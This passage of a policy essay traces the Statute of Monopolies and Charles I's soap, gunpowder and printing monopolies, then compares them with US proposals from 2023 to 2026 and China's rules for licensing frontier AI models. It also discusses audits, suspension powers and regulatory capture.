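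| Existing public offices | The office for writing subpoenas had lasted through eleven Parliaments without complaint, according to one member |
| Alum | The works had cost the king £50,000, and he now let them for £10,000 a year |
| The hostmen, who shipped Newcastle's coal | They paid the crown twelve pence on each chaldron, a measure of coal, and kept the river clear |
| Licences for taverns and the sale of wine | Payments had to go to the crown, not to a private person |
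| Four named patents, for glass, calf-skins, the blue pigment smalt, and smelting iron with coal | The Commons accepted the one for glass only to get the bill passed |

An exemption did not make a grant lawful. Coke told the Lords that the Commons did not mean to confirm these grants, only to leave them as they were. Somebody sued over an exempted patent could still have used Allen's defence against Darcy, for example, but could not have claimed treble damages. The Privy Council nevertheless later treated some of the exemptions as Parliament's approval.

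### The licences that the act condemned

Clause 1 also banned one kind of licensing. The crown could no longer grant anyone the power "to give licence or toleration" for something against a law. A patent to sell tanners exemptions from the Act that regulated their trade would now have been void, even if its holder sold one to every tanner who asked.

Nachbar explains why Parliament could reasonably treat that seller as a monopolist. If a sole seller of cards could add sixpence to the price of a pack, a man with the sole power to license card-makers could collect the same sixpence by charging them for permission, and the public would pay the same higher price.

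The king kept his own power to dispense with a statute. The test case at the conference was James Maxwell's patent to export 18,000 calf-skins despite a legal ban. Coke answered that the king could dispense with a statute himself but could not give anyone else the power to do so, and that the bill therefore did not apply to Maxwell, but Parliament exempted him by name anyway.

The act also left alone licences that a statute required, such as those that justices of the peace granted to alehouse-keepers. The justices were applying a law, whereas the holder of a dispensing grant sold permission to break one. Letting a company sell exemptions from an AI safety law would be a modern equivalent of the forbidden grant, but letting a public agency approve models under that law would not.

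It is harder to tell whether the act covered Mompesson's inns patent. Keeping an inn broke no statute, so his licences were not tolerations against a law. Dent reads the act as also banning patents to regulate a trade, unless a company or an established office-holder had them. That may be right, but a court would probably have had to rely on the vague words "any other monopolies", and James had already cancelled the patent. The condition in the tavern exemption would not have been much protection against a man like Mompesson either, because the money from his inn licences was also supposed to go to the Exchequer.

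The act dealt more clearly with people who collected penalties for profit. It voided any promise of a fine or forfeiture made before a court had given judgment, much as the judges had advised in 1604. Dent counts the act as one of three from that year meant to control private enforcement.

### Free trade, parliamentary control or compromise?

Parliament did not leave trade free in 1624, because it kept the privileges of the guilds and merchant companies, many of which existed to keep outsiders from trading. Many American judges and legal scholars treat Darcy v Allen and the act as a rejection of state monopolies in general, although these privileges survived. Some even argue that the case and the act limit the exclusive rights Congress may grant today. The breadth of clause 1 and Coke's idea of a monopoly as something taken from the common stock give this reading some support.

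Nachbar sees the act as a transfer of control over trade from the crown to Parliament. In his account, nearly everyone in politics was a mercantilist, who thought the state should manage trade to increase the nation's wealth, so members of Parliament objected to the crown managing it without them. Clause 7 fits this view well, because it protected exclusive privileges that Parliament had confirmed. So does the ban on dispensing grants, since a statute has little effect if a courtier can sell exemptions from it. But the transfer was incomplete, because Parliament left the crown in charge of printing, munitions and alum, and had the courts judge disputed grants.

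Dent calls the act a political compromise and attributes its timing to war and money. Prince Charles wanted Parliament to pay for a war against Spain and would concede a good deal at home to get the money. Price thought the bill passed without much difficulty except over its form, but on the evidence Dent cites, the Lords accepted it only after Charles intervened in person. Dent also doubts that the abuses were worse in the 1620s than earlier in the reign, or that the wider public was especially angry. The only specific public remark he found was reported by Robert Cecil, Elizabeth's secretary of state, who in 1601 heard somebody in the street bless the enemies of monopolies. The petitions Paterson studied show more discontent, though mostly from people with a trade to protect.

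The debates give much better evidence of compromise over the exemptions than over the ban. Coke reported that the Lords raised about seventeen objections but found no fault with the body of the bill. James had already declared the main prohibition in 1610, and Deazley treats the act largely as a restatement of existing law. Members added a way to enforce the ban that did not depend on another royal promise, and they do not seem to have bargained much of that away. They were less firm about company privileges. Coke told the Lords that a charter giving sole rights of buying and selling would fall within the ban, but clause 9 let companies keep whatever rights they had before. Bacon's complaint of 1601 therefore still applied, since Parliament had outlawed courtiers' monopolies but spared those of companies.

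## What happened in the trades the statute exempted?

Charles I, who succeeded James in 1625, made heavy use of the exemption for companies. He ruled without a Parliament from 1629 to 1640, so he had to raise money without its vote. One way was to charter a group of traders as a company and give it control of their whole industry. Price considers the exemption the weakest point of the act. He thinks members of Parliament wanted to protect the small masters in the craft companies and therefore failed to see that a company could be a monopoly too.

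James had used the same method before the act, when he incorporated London's starchmakers in 1607, and the Grocers complained that starch then doubled in price. Companies appealed to Charles, who was short of money, because they could raise capital from many people and collect a fee on every unit sold, at no expense to him. He incorporated the makers of playing cards in and around London, let them search for cards throughout England, and then arranged to buy their cards and resell them. He expected to make at least £5,000 a year, but near the end of the 1630s cards and dice together brought in £750. The London silkweavers gained control of silkweaving across the kingdom, including the old centre at Canterbury, and under the same bargain were to suppress a recent invention, the broad loom.

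### The Westminster soap company

In 1623 two men named Jones and Palmer obtained a patent for a new hard soap. London's aldermen had it tested the next year. Their committee reported that, with much labour, it washed coarse linen as well as ordinary soap did, but that it destroyed fine linen. Little came of the project until 1632, when Charles I incorporated the Company of Soapmakers of Westminster to work the patent. The company promised to make 5,000 tons a year and to pay him £4 a ton, or £20,000 a year.

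Legally, other people could still make soap. The company's only exclusive right was to search for soap and test it, supposedly to protect the public from bad soap. But Charles soon banned imports and ordered English makers to use only vegetable oil, a rule that none of the independent makers could meet. The company's own searchers enforced the rule, so nobody outside the company checked what its members used. In 1634 Charles let only the company use fish oil again, because dyers and wool-combers disliked the new soap. Fish oil was probably no more harmful in a rival's soap than in the company's, so this exception is hard to justify as protection for the public.

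The crown prosecuted sixteen London soapmakers in Star Chamber, a court in which the king's councillors sat as judges. In May 1633 the court imprisoned them, barred them from the trade and fined them between £500 and £1,500 each. Two died in custody. The Privy Council then arranged a second washing trial, after which the lord mayor certified that the company's soap was good. The company refused to admit some men who had served a full seven-year apprenticeship. By 1635 shopkeepers could not legally sell anyone else's soap.

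In 1636 the Westminster company raised the payment it promised Charles to £6 a ton, and in return he let it charge more. According to a pamphlet of the time, soft soap that had sold for 50 or 54 shillings a barrel now cost almost 75. The company had survived largely because of the lord treasurer, the Earl of Portland, who took a few thousand pounds in bribes. After he died, the independent soapmakers won the support of Archbishop Laud, and in 1637 they obtained a charter for a London company of their own. They promised the king £8 a ton and agreed to buy out the Westminster company for £43,000.

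The London soapmakers paid another £20,050 for the plant and materials, so the £43,000 bought only permission to return to their own trade. Price deducts £8,000 that went to the king and £6,000 for lawsuits, which leaves the Westminster company a profit of nearly £30,000. He doubts that the buyers ever paid the full sum. Even so, the sum they agreed to shows how valuable the privilege had become, and it gave them a strong reason to recover the money from their customers.

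### How much reached the king, and what Parliament did

The Earl of Clarendon, a moderate royalist who wrote a history of the Civil War, estimated that such projects took £200,000 a year from the public and that barely £1,500 of it reached Charles. The £1,500 is much too low for the end of the period. Price found that soap then brought the king £30,825 a year, wine licences £30,000 and tobacco licences £13,050. With playing cards and dice, the total was over £74,000, about fifty times Clarendon's figure. He may have been closer for the early 1630s, since the Westminster company seems to have paid little or nothing until it was wound up.

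Clarendon was probably right that most of the money did not reach the king. John Pym, a leading opponent of the monopolies, told the Commons in 1640 that the wine patent brought in £230,000, of which the king received £30,000, about an eighth. A semi-official estimate the following year confirmed the £30,000. The £230,000 is Pym's own figure, and he was arguing against the patent.

In the Long Parliament, which met in November 1640, Sir John Colepeper complained that monopolists "shelter themselves under the name of a Corporation". The Commons barred monopolists from sitting in the House and expelled several members. In 1641 it condemned the Westminster company's patents, the proclamations that supported them and the Star Chamber prosecutions. It resolved that the company's projectors and referees should compensate the London soapmakers, but the measure against the projectors and referees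 eventually died in committee.

Parliament left the London company alone, although it too was keeping other people out of the trade. Price suggests that this was because the company's members were at least mostly working soapmakers, and because a few large works made it easier to collect the new tax that Parliament put on soap in 1643. Independent makers sued the company under the Statute of Monopolies, saying that it had broken into their houses and seized their goods. The company prolonged the case for fifteen years and won it in 1656. The judge held that a charter for the better ordering of a trade could be lawful even if it hurt some people, but not if it put the trade into "one or a few hands". The independent makers tried to appeal, but Parliament stopped them.

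### Gunpowder and saltpetre

The crown had long treated gunpowder as a special case. In 1601, when Elizabeth cancelled other unpopular patents, she promised only to reform the one for saltpetre, which makes up about three-quarters of gunpowder. Collectors called saltpetremen extracted it from earth soaked with dung and urine. Their commissions let them dig in other people's stables, cellars and pigeon houses and requisition carts at a fixed rate. Charles forbade owners to pave the floors of their pigeon houses.

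The commissions protected most of an inhabited house, but in 1630 Sir Francis Seymour complained that the saltpetremen dug up halls and broke in if anyone resisted. *A History of Surrey* (Malden, 1905) describes the losses of a Wiltshire rector, the father of the architect Christopher Wren. The saltpetremen undermined his pigeon house until a wall fell, then refused to pay for it.

They sold the saltpetre to a contractor, who made it into gunpowder for the crown. From 1589 to 1636 the contractor was usually a member of the Evelyn family of Surrey. For some years the arrangement worked well. The Evelyns and their partners charged 7 or 8 pence a pound when foreign powder cost the crown 12. Under their contract of 1599 they could sell what the crown did not need to the public at 10 pence. Nearly three years later, officials reported that the partners had made every monthly delivery and had powder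 to spare.

Gunpowder supplies failed in the 1620s, mainly because the crown did not pay its bills. Between 1629 and 1633 John Evelyn supplied only a twelfth of the powder he had contracted for (Morris 2000, *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage and Gunpowder*).

The crown also obstructed people who could have made more gunpowder. During a shortage in 1624 it let the East India Company set up powder mills, but the next year it stopped the work because the mills might disturb the deer in Windsor Forest. Lord Carew, who was in charge of the royal munitions, had already warned that the company's mills would cost the king his share of the profit on Evelyn's powder. Another official, Sir John Coke, replied that the matter was "of more consequence than private profit or pleasure". The company got a patent in 1626, but the Privy Council made it give the patent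 up in 1632 after Evelyn complained about the competition.

In 1635 Charles took over the sale of gunpowder. By early 1637 he was paying his new contractors, Samuel Cordwell and George Collins, 7½ pence a pound and charging the public 18 pence. He also banned imports. *The Cordwell family, gunpowder producers at Chilworth 1636–1650* calls the monopoly a great success for the king, although it added to his quarrel with Parliament.

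Parliament ended the gunpowder monopoly in 1641, with a law now known as the *Gunpowder Act 1640*. The act let anyone make, import or sell gunpowder. Officials who tried to enforce a contrary patent or proclamation faced the penalties of praemunire, as under the act of 1624. The preamble blames the monopoly for excessive prices, the decay of many powder works and a kingdom "very much weakened and indangered". It says that, as a result, pirates had captured ships and enslaved their crews.

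Morris's figures support the complaint about prices, since the public had been paying about 10 pence a pound before Charles took over. The claim about decayed works is partly true, since officials shut down mills in Bristol and elsewhere, but the owners often started up again.

The danger to the kingdom is harder to establish. The worst shortages came before Charles took over sales, and they had more to do with unpaid bills. Cordwell and Collins delivered 94 per cent of the contracted powder between 1637 and 1639. The high price does not fully explain this, because Evelyn's deliveries had already recovered by 1635. The high price may well have left merchant ships short of powder, and sales were falling by 1640, but the preamble gives no figures for ships lost as a result.

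The monopoly did turn out to be dangerous for Charles I. When the Civil War began in 1642, most of the powder mills were in and around London, which Parliament controlled. Charles had to rely on men his officials had tried to put out of business, including William Baber of Bristol, who delivered nearly 150 barrels in the first half of 1643. In 1668 Baber told Charles II that he was still owed money and that his creditors were tormenting him (*1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder*).

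The state still had some control over the gunpowder trade after opening it. By October 1643 Parliament had authorised its own agents to dig for saltpetre in stables and pigeon houses. Much later, Britain licensed powder mills for safety, but the state no longer made money by keeping competitors out. *History of Gunpowder Legislation in the United Kingdom* describes an act of 1860 that required a new mill to have a licence and stand a safe distance from others. If the local magistrates refused a licence, the Secretary of State could grant one.

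### Printing

The crown wanted to control printing mainly so that it could control what people read. Deazley connects the 1624 exemption for printing with James's attempts to stop public discussion of the war in Germany. The printer Thomas Archer went to prison in 1621 over his war news. That September, James gave two booksellers, Nicholas Bourne and Nathaniel Butter, the sole right to publish news, provided that an official read it first. This monopoly made censorship easier because the official had only two publishers to watch, and both had a valuable privilege to lose. They kept the monopoly until 1632, when Charles banned all such newspapers at the Spanish ambassador's request.

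The Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, had a similar bargain with the crown on a larger scale. Its charter of 1557 restricted printing to its members and people with royal permission. Its officers could search for illegal books, which saved the crown the expense of policing the trade. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it. In 1637 Star Chamber limited London to twenty master printers and required books to be officially licensed before publication.

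The Long Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641 but introduced its own licensing of books in 1643. An act of 1662 restored most of the old system. Judges approved law books, secretaries of state approved works on history and politics, and bishops approved most of the rest. Nobody new could become a master printer until the number had fallen to twenty. The act also protected the exclusive rights recorded in the register of the Stationers' Company.

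Opponents of the system had two complaints. One was that officials should not decide what people may read. John Milton argued in *Areopagitica* (1644) that readers find the truth by comparing it with error, although he also suspected that "old patentees and monopolizers" were behind the licensing order. John Locke, in notes for a member of Parliament in 1694 and 1695, thought a man should be free to print whatever he might say and answer for it afterwards if he broke the law.

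Locke's other complaint was about monopoly. The Stationers claimed the sole right to print many of the Latin classics, and he said their editions were expensive and bad. He called the Company "lazy" and "ignorant", and wanted a time limit on rights over books. Ending censorship would not by itself have lowered the price of the classics, and bishops could still have banned books even if anyone had been allowed to become a printer.

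The Commons declined to renew the act in 1695, and it lapsed. The historian Thomas Macaulay later pointed out that the reasons they gave the Lords were about fees, house searches, delays to imported books and restrictions on trade, and did not mention the principle of a free press. Members may have cared more about these grievances than about that principle, or thought the Lords would. Either way, the act's commercial abuses meant its opponents could argue against it without having to defend free speech.

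Printers soon opened presses in provincial towns. The government could still prosecute authors and publishers for what they had printed. The booksellers had lost their protection and campaigned for a replacement. In 1710 Parliament passed the first copyright act, which protected existing books for twenty-one years and new ones for an initial fourteen, apparently following the terms that the Statute of Monopolies had set for inventions.

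### Is an AI licence like a press licence?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the world faced a "printing press moment". He proposed an agency that would license AI systems and could withdraw the licence of a company that did not meet safety standards. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle compared this with Elizabeth I's grants of printing rights, which he describes as an attempt to regulate and censor printing.

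Yandle, known for his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", argues that a regulation lasts best when some people support it for moral reasons and others because they profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays, and so did bootleggers, who could then sell it without legal competition. He accepts that Altman's motives may be sincere, but points out that OpenAI would benefit from helping to write standards that its competitors had to meet.

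The Stationers' Company fits this theory well. The same searches helped the crown suppress books it considered dangerous and helped the Company suppress its competitors. The crown also depended on the Company's knowledge of the trade. An AI regulator could similarly come to depend on the largest developers if no one else had the expertise to design its tests.

Elizabeth's printing grants were monopolies, often over a whole class of books, such as law books, whereas Altman proposed a form of safety approval. The press licensing of 1662 is a closer comparison because it required approval in advance, though it also capped the number of printers. Its licensers also judged opinions, and an author could not satisfy a hostile bishop by writing more carefully. An AI licensing agency should be able to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without judging anyone's beliefs. That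 difference would shrink if the agency also decided what a model could say about politics or religion.

Yandle expects attempts to control AI to fail eventually, as attempts to control printing did. But a printer could hide a small press in a house, whereas training the most advanced AI models requires large data centres. A training licence would therefore be easier to enforce, whether against a dangerous developer or an unwelcome competitor.

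Gunpowder and printing show that a real concern for security did not prevent abuse, so Altman's appeal to safety is not enough to justify a licence. But gunpowder, printing and soap cannot show that such a concern always invites abuse, because all three trades are remembered largely because people complained about them. The Evelyns' early contracts, for example, gave the crown cheap and reliable powder. The terms of the gunpowder trade later changed more than its purpose did. Elizabeth mainly bought gunpowder and wanted it cheap, while Charles, once he controlled all sales, made more money when it was expensive.

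Locke's alternative, punishing people afterwards, may suit books better than AI. A court could fine a libeller, and other writers could answer him. Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If he is right about the danger, a lawsuit afterwards would be of little use. Locke's approach looks much stronger if the likely harms are smaller and courts can trace them to a company. It is close to the product liability that Sacks prefers.

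## Which proposals for frontier AI amount to a licence?

People in Washington have used "licensing" to describe most of the range between Locke's approach and a press licence. The proposals are easier to sort by what happens if the responsible official does nothing. If the developer has to keep waiting, the law requires a licence. Otherwise, officials have at most a power to step in. An understaffed agency would hold up safe models under a licensing law, but would let untested ones through if it only had a power to step in.

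### The proposals of 2023

The agency that Sam Altman proposed in May 2023 would have issued licences in this strict sense, though only for systems above a certain level of capability. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues examined the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards, and a duty on developers to register and report so that regulators would know which systems were coming. To enforce the standards, they considered letting an authority punish violations, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one.

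In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a broader, one-page framework. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. A small facial-recognition firm could therefore have needed a licence. Licence-holders would have to manage risks, test their models before release and report incidents. Most later American proposals instead use a compute threshold, applying rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10²⁶ operations.

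### A compulsory test with no pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models above the threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, which could include the training data and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it). A developer that released a model without taking part, including by publishing it as open source, would pay at least $1 million a day.

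A developer that cooperated fully with the tests but did badly could apparently still release its model, unless Congress passed another law. The bill is therefore a licence whose only condition is cooperation. LegisLetter lists no deadline for the tests, so a company that had handed everything over might still have to wait for the department to finish testing.

The bill postpones the harder decision about a permanent system. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for one, including recommendations on standards or licensing. It would also prepare options for extreme cases, including nationalisation. That is closer to an exclusive right than anything in the other American proposals discussed here, although the state would hold the right. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the two senators regard planning for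 extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and had not debated it on the floor by mid-2026.

Another design adds a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model regardless of its findings, and the developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up. A deadline protects developers from slow evaluations, but it also gives any developer that dislikes testing a reason to lobby against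 the center's budget.

### Approval before release

The proposal closest to safety approval is a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published on 7 October 2026. Under the framework, as described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and AI agents that improve themselves or escape from secure test environments. Companies should not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. This is a licence, because the model would stay inside the company if the auditor did nothing.

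The framework also proposes separate standards for open-source models. These could matter a good deal to smaller developers, because a company that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them and might be unable to meet a rule written for a company that runs its own model.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the framework as principles for Congress, not a bill. Cantwell has said that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). A bill would have to specify how the agencies' testing would fit with the independent audit, who would choose and pay the auditor, and whether a developer could challenge a failed audit in court.

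### Published plans, hired examiners and an emergency brake

The most detailed proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and, every six months, undergo an audit by a licensed "independent verification organization". Testing by the government itself would be voluntary.

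On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a revised version of these rules in the U.S. House of Representatives as a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides developers above the compute threshold into three tiers. All would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. "Large" developers, which have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Only "very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a verification organisation, so the heaviest duty would apply to far fewer companies than in the June draft. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

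One clause of the bill resembles a licence but is in practice a registration requirement. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. The fees may not exceed the cost of running the register, so the government would not profit from them as Charles I did from each ton of soap.

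The bill does require the verification organisations to hold a licence. To grant one, the Commerce Department would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate. The bill sets no limit on how many could qualify, and Congress's auditors would report every year on barriers to entering the business. But very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one being licensed and available. If no others had qualified by then, they would all have to hire that one, at whatever price it asked.

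A verifier could not stop a release. At least every six months, it would assess the developer, including the developer's internal use of its models, and recommend corrections. The developer would have fourteen days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would send the result to the Commerce Department and publish the assessment with sensitive details removed. The bill punishes developers that fail to respond, but it does not clearly punish one that responds but rejects the advice.

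If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Breaking a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The power to suspend is severe, but it is not a licence, because the developer needs no permission until the secretary acts.

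The rules on appeals are unusually detailed. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The hearing is not independent, because the secretary or an official chosen by the secretary conducts it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

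But unless a final order followed, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore suspend a model for six weeks and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge on any other grounds. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks might be long enough for a rival to release a competing model.

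### Informal permission and the progress of the bills

The American government has already acted as if developers needed its permission to release models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The group calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A company that receives such a request has no published standard to meet and no obvious decision to appeal.

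The FRONTIER Act would restrict this practice. Its emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. In 1624, Coke similarly wanted to stop royal messages from delaying lawsuits. But the Act's rule applies only to that ground, so an official might avoid it by giving a different reason.

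The bill would also bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for auditing catastrophic risks, including certification or other approval before release. It would therefore rule out most state licences for frontier AI without creating a federal one. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, but the July bill's restriction has no end date.

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (Policy Soup, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*). After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, one of the bill's supporters, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed in August for a September committee session to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on 16 September the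 chairman of Energy and Commerce, Brett Guthrie, would not set a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill and said the vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). If so, the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bill, because bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January.

Other AI bills have also stalled. In mid-September, none of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month.

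### Amodei's power to block

Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. The fourth is included because AI that speeds up AI research could make the other three arrive sooner. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would also have developers continually disclose test results, risks and incidents.

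Amodei limits the power to those four risks and asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An official therefore could not lawfully block a chatbot because they disliked its opinions. However, the essay does not describe the protections. They matter more here than under the FRONTIER Act, because officials have more discretion in deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" than in deciding whether it is imminent.

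Whether this is a licence depends on how a bill is worded. Under aircraft certification, which Amodei takes as his model, nothing flies without approval, so a bill that copied it exactly would require safety approval before release. But the power he lists is one to "block or deter" release, which suggests that a developer could go ahead after testing if the government did not object. A bill that followed his list would create compulsory testing with a government veto. The difference would matter most to a company that officials had no particular wish to help, since under an approval system they could stop its release by not answering.

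Amodei wrote that a strict law would have been premature in 2023 or 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He also expects that governments may later need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. His November essay already goes further. Besides the power to block training, he now wants outside evaluators to work inside a company, with access much like an employee's. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better successor. He still opposes a general pause.

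The wait is not a licence, because it would end without anyone's permission. Its effect on competition would depend on how lawmakers defined "much stronger". If they compared a new model with the best in the world, the wait would apply mainly to the leading companies and let others catch up. If they compared it with the developer's own previous model, the wait could slow a newcomer that was improving quickly from a low base.

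Requiring permission to train a model affects competition more directly than requiring permission to release it. A company refused permission to train may have nothing to sell and no way to show that its methods are safe, whereas one refused permission to release can change its safeguards and apply again, and it keeps what it learned by building the model. The government would also have to decide on training earlier, when there was less of a model to test.

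### China's system

China already makes companies wait for permission to offer generative AI to the public. Under interim rules in force since 15 August 2023, a provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly every general chatbot. In practice, a company does not launch its service until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has accepted the application, although the government describes the procedure as filing. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to everyone only at the end of August 2023, once the regulator had cleared the first group of services.

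The regulator says it had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. A company whose product runs on an already cleared model can use a simpler registration with a local office.

The tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers. Under a technical standard from 2024, applicants are asked to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate forbidden list. The first risk to be tested is content that violates "core socialist values". The regulator therefore judges opinions, as England's licensers did under the act of 1662, but unlike that act, the rules do not limit the number of businesses.

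The Chinese rules do not apply to a company that trains a model for research or uses it internally without offering it to the public. They control who may speak to the public through AI, whereas Amodei would let a government stop a company from building a dangerous system at all. The number of approvals shows that requiring prior permission need not limit a market to a few firms. However, it is weak evidence of what a frontier licence would cost, since many of the approved services were much less advanced than the models American lawmakers have in mind.

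### Caps and exclusive rights

The main differences concern when a developer needs permission and what it can do after a refusal.

| Proposal or system | What triggers the duty | Prior permission? | Who decides | On what criteria | Cap on numbers? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Developer must take part in federal testing | Department of Energy | Cooperation; no stated pass mark | None | None listed in LegisLetter's summary |
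| Great American AI Act draft | Same threshold; audits above $500 million in yearly revenue | No | Developer, assessed by licensed verifiers | Adequate control of catastrophic risk | None | No approval to refuse |
| FRONTIER Act | Same threshold; heavier duties for bigger companies | No, but large developers must register | Developer; Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk, for a suspension | None | Hearing, then court review of final orders |
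| Cantwell's framework | AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Yes, an independent audit | Auditors applying NIST standards | Safety standards for catastrophic risks | None among its principles | None among its principles |
| Amodei's proposals | A compute threshold and company size | Testing, yes; approval, unclear | Government, after third-party tests | Unacceptable risk in four areas | None | Defined administrative process; no stated right to go to court |
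| China's system | A public service that can influence opinion | Yes | Cyberspace Administration | Security and political content | None | None in the interim rules |

None of these texts limits the number of developers or gives any company an exclusive right, so none is a monopoly grant. None directs officials to consider whether the market needs another developer, so none is formally a control on entry. If they would still protect incumbents, as some critics allege, the protection would come from the cost of complying or from how officials used their discretion.

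The texts do not forbid a cap either. For example, a regulator under Cantwell's framework could in principle approve a few companies and then tell the rest that it had no auditors free. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by requiring developers to hire a verifier only once one is available. But it has no provision for what a very large developer should do if the only available verifier later loses its licence.

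The proposals closest to a licence also provide the least detail on appeals. The FRONTIER Act, which would normally let a developer release a model without permission, sets out hearings, deadlines and a court. Cantwell's principles would keep a model off the market until it passed an audit, but they do not include a right to challenge the result, partly because a statement of principles is shorter than a bill. Still, a developer has more need of a deadline and a court when it cannot sell without permission.

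## What happens when a licence controls who may enter a trade?

Many twentieth-century licensing laws, unlike the American proposals for frontier AI, let officials refuse a safe applicant because the market already had enough firms. Economists have had decades to measure the results, and much of their work starts from a theory that George Stigler published in 1971.

### Why a small industry can beat a large public

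Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries obtain from politicians in exchange for votes and money. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which he said cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was about $25 for each of the country's roughly 200 million people. Few voters would study import quotas to save $25, but the oil companies had billions at stake and could pay for lobbyists and campaigns. A congressman who voted against the quotas could therefore expect strong opposition from the companies and little support from motorists.

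The theory also explains why an industry might want the state to limit its competitors rather than give it cash. By Stigler's figures, the oil industry would have been equally happy with a subsidy of $2.5 billion, at half the cost to the public. But a subsidy attracts new firms, which claim a share of it. If the state keeps new firms out, the existing ones keep the whole gain. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

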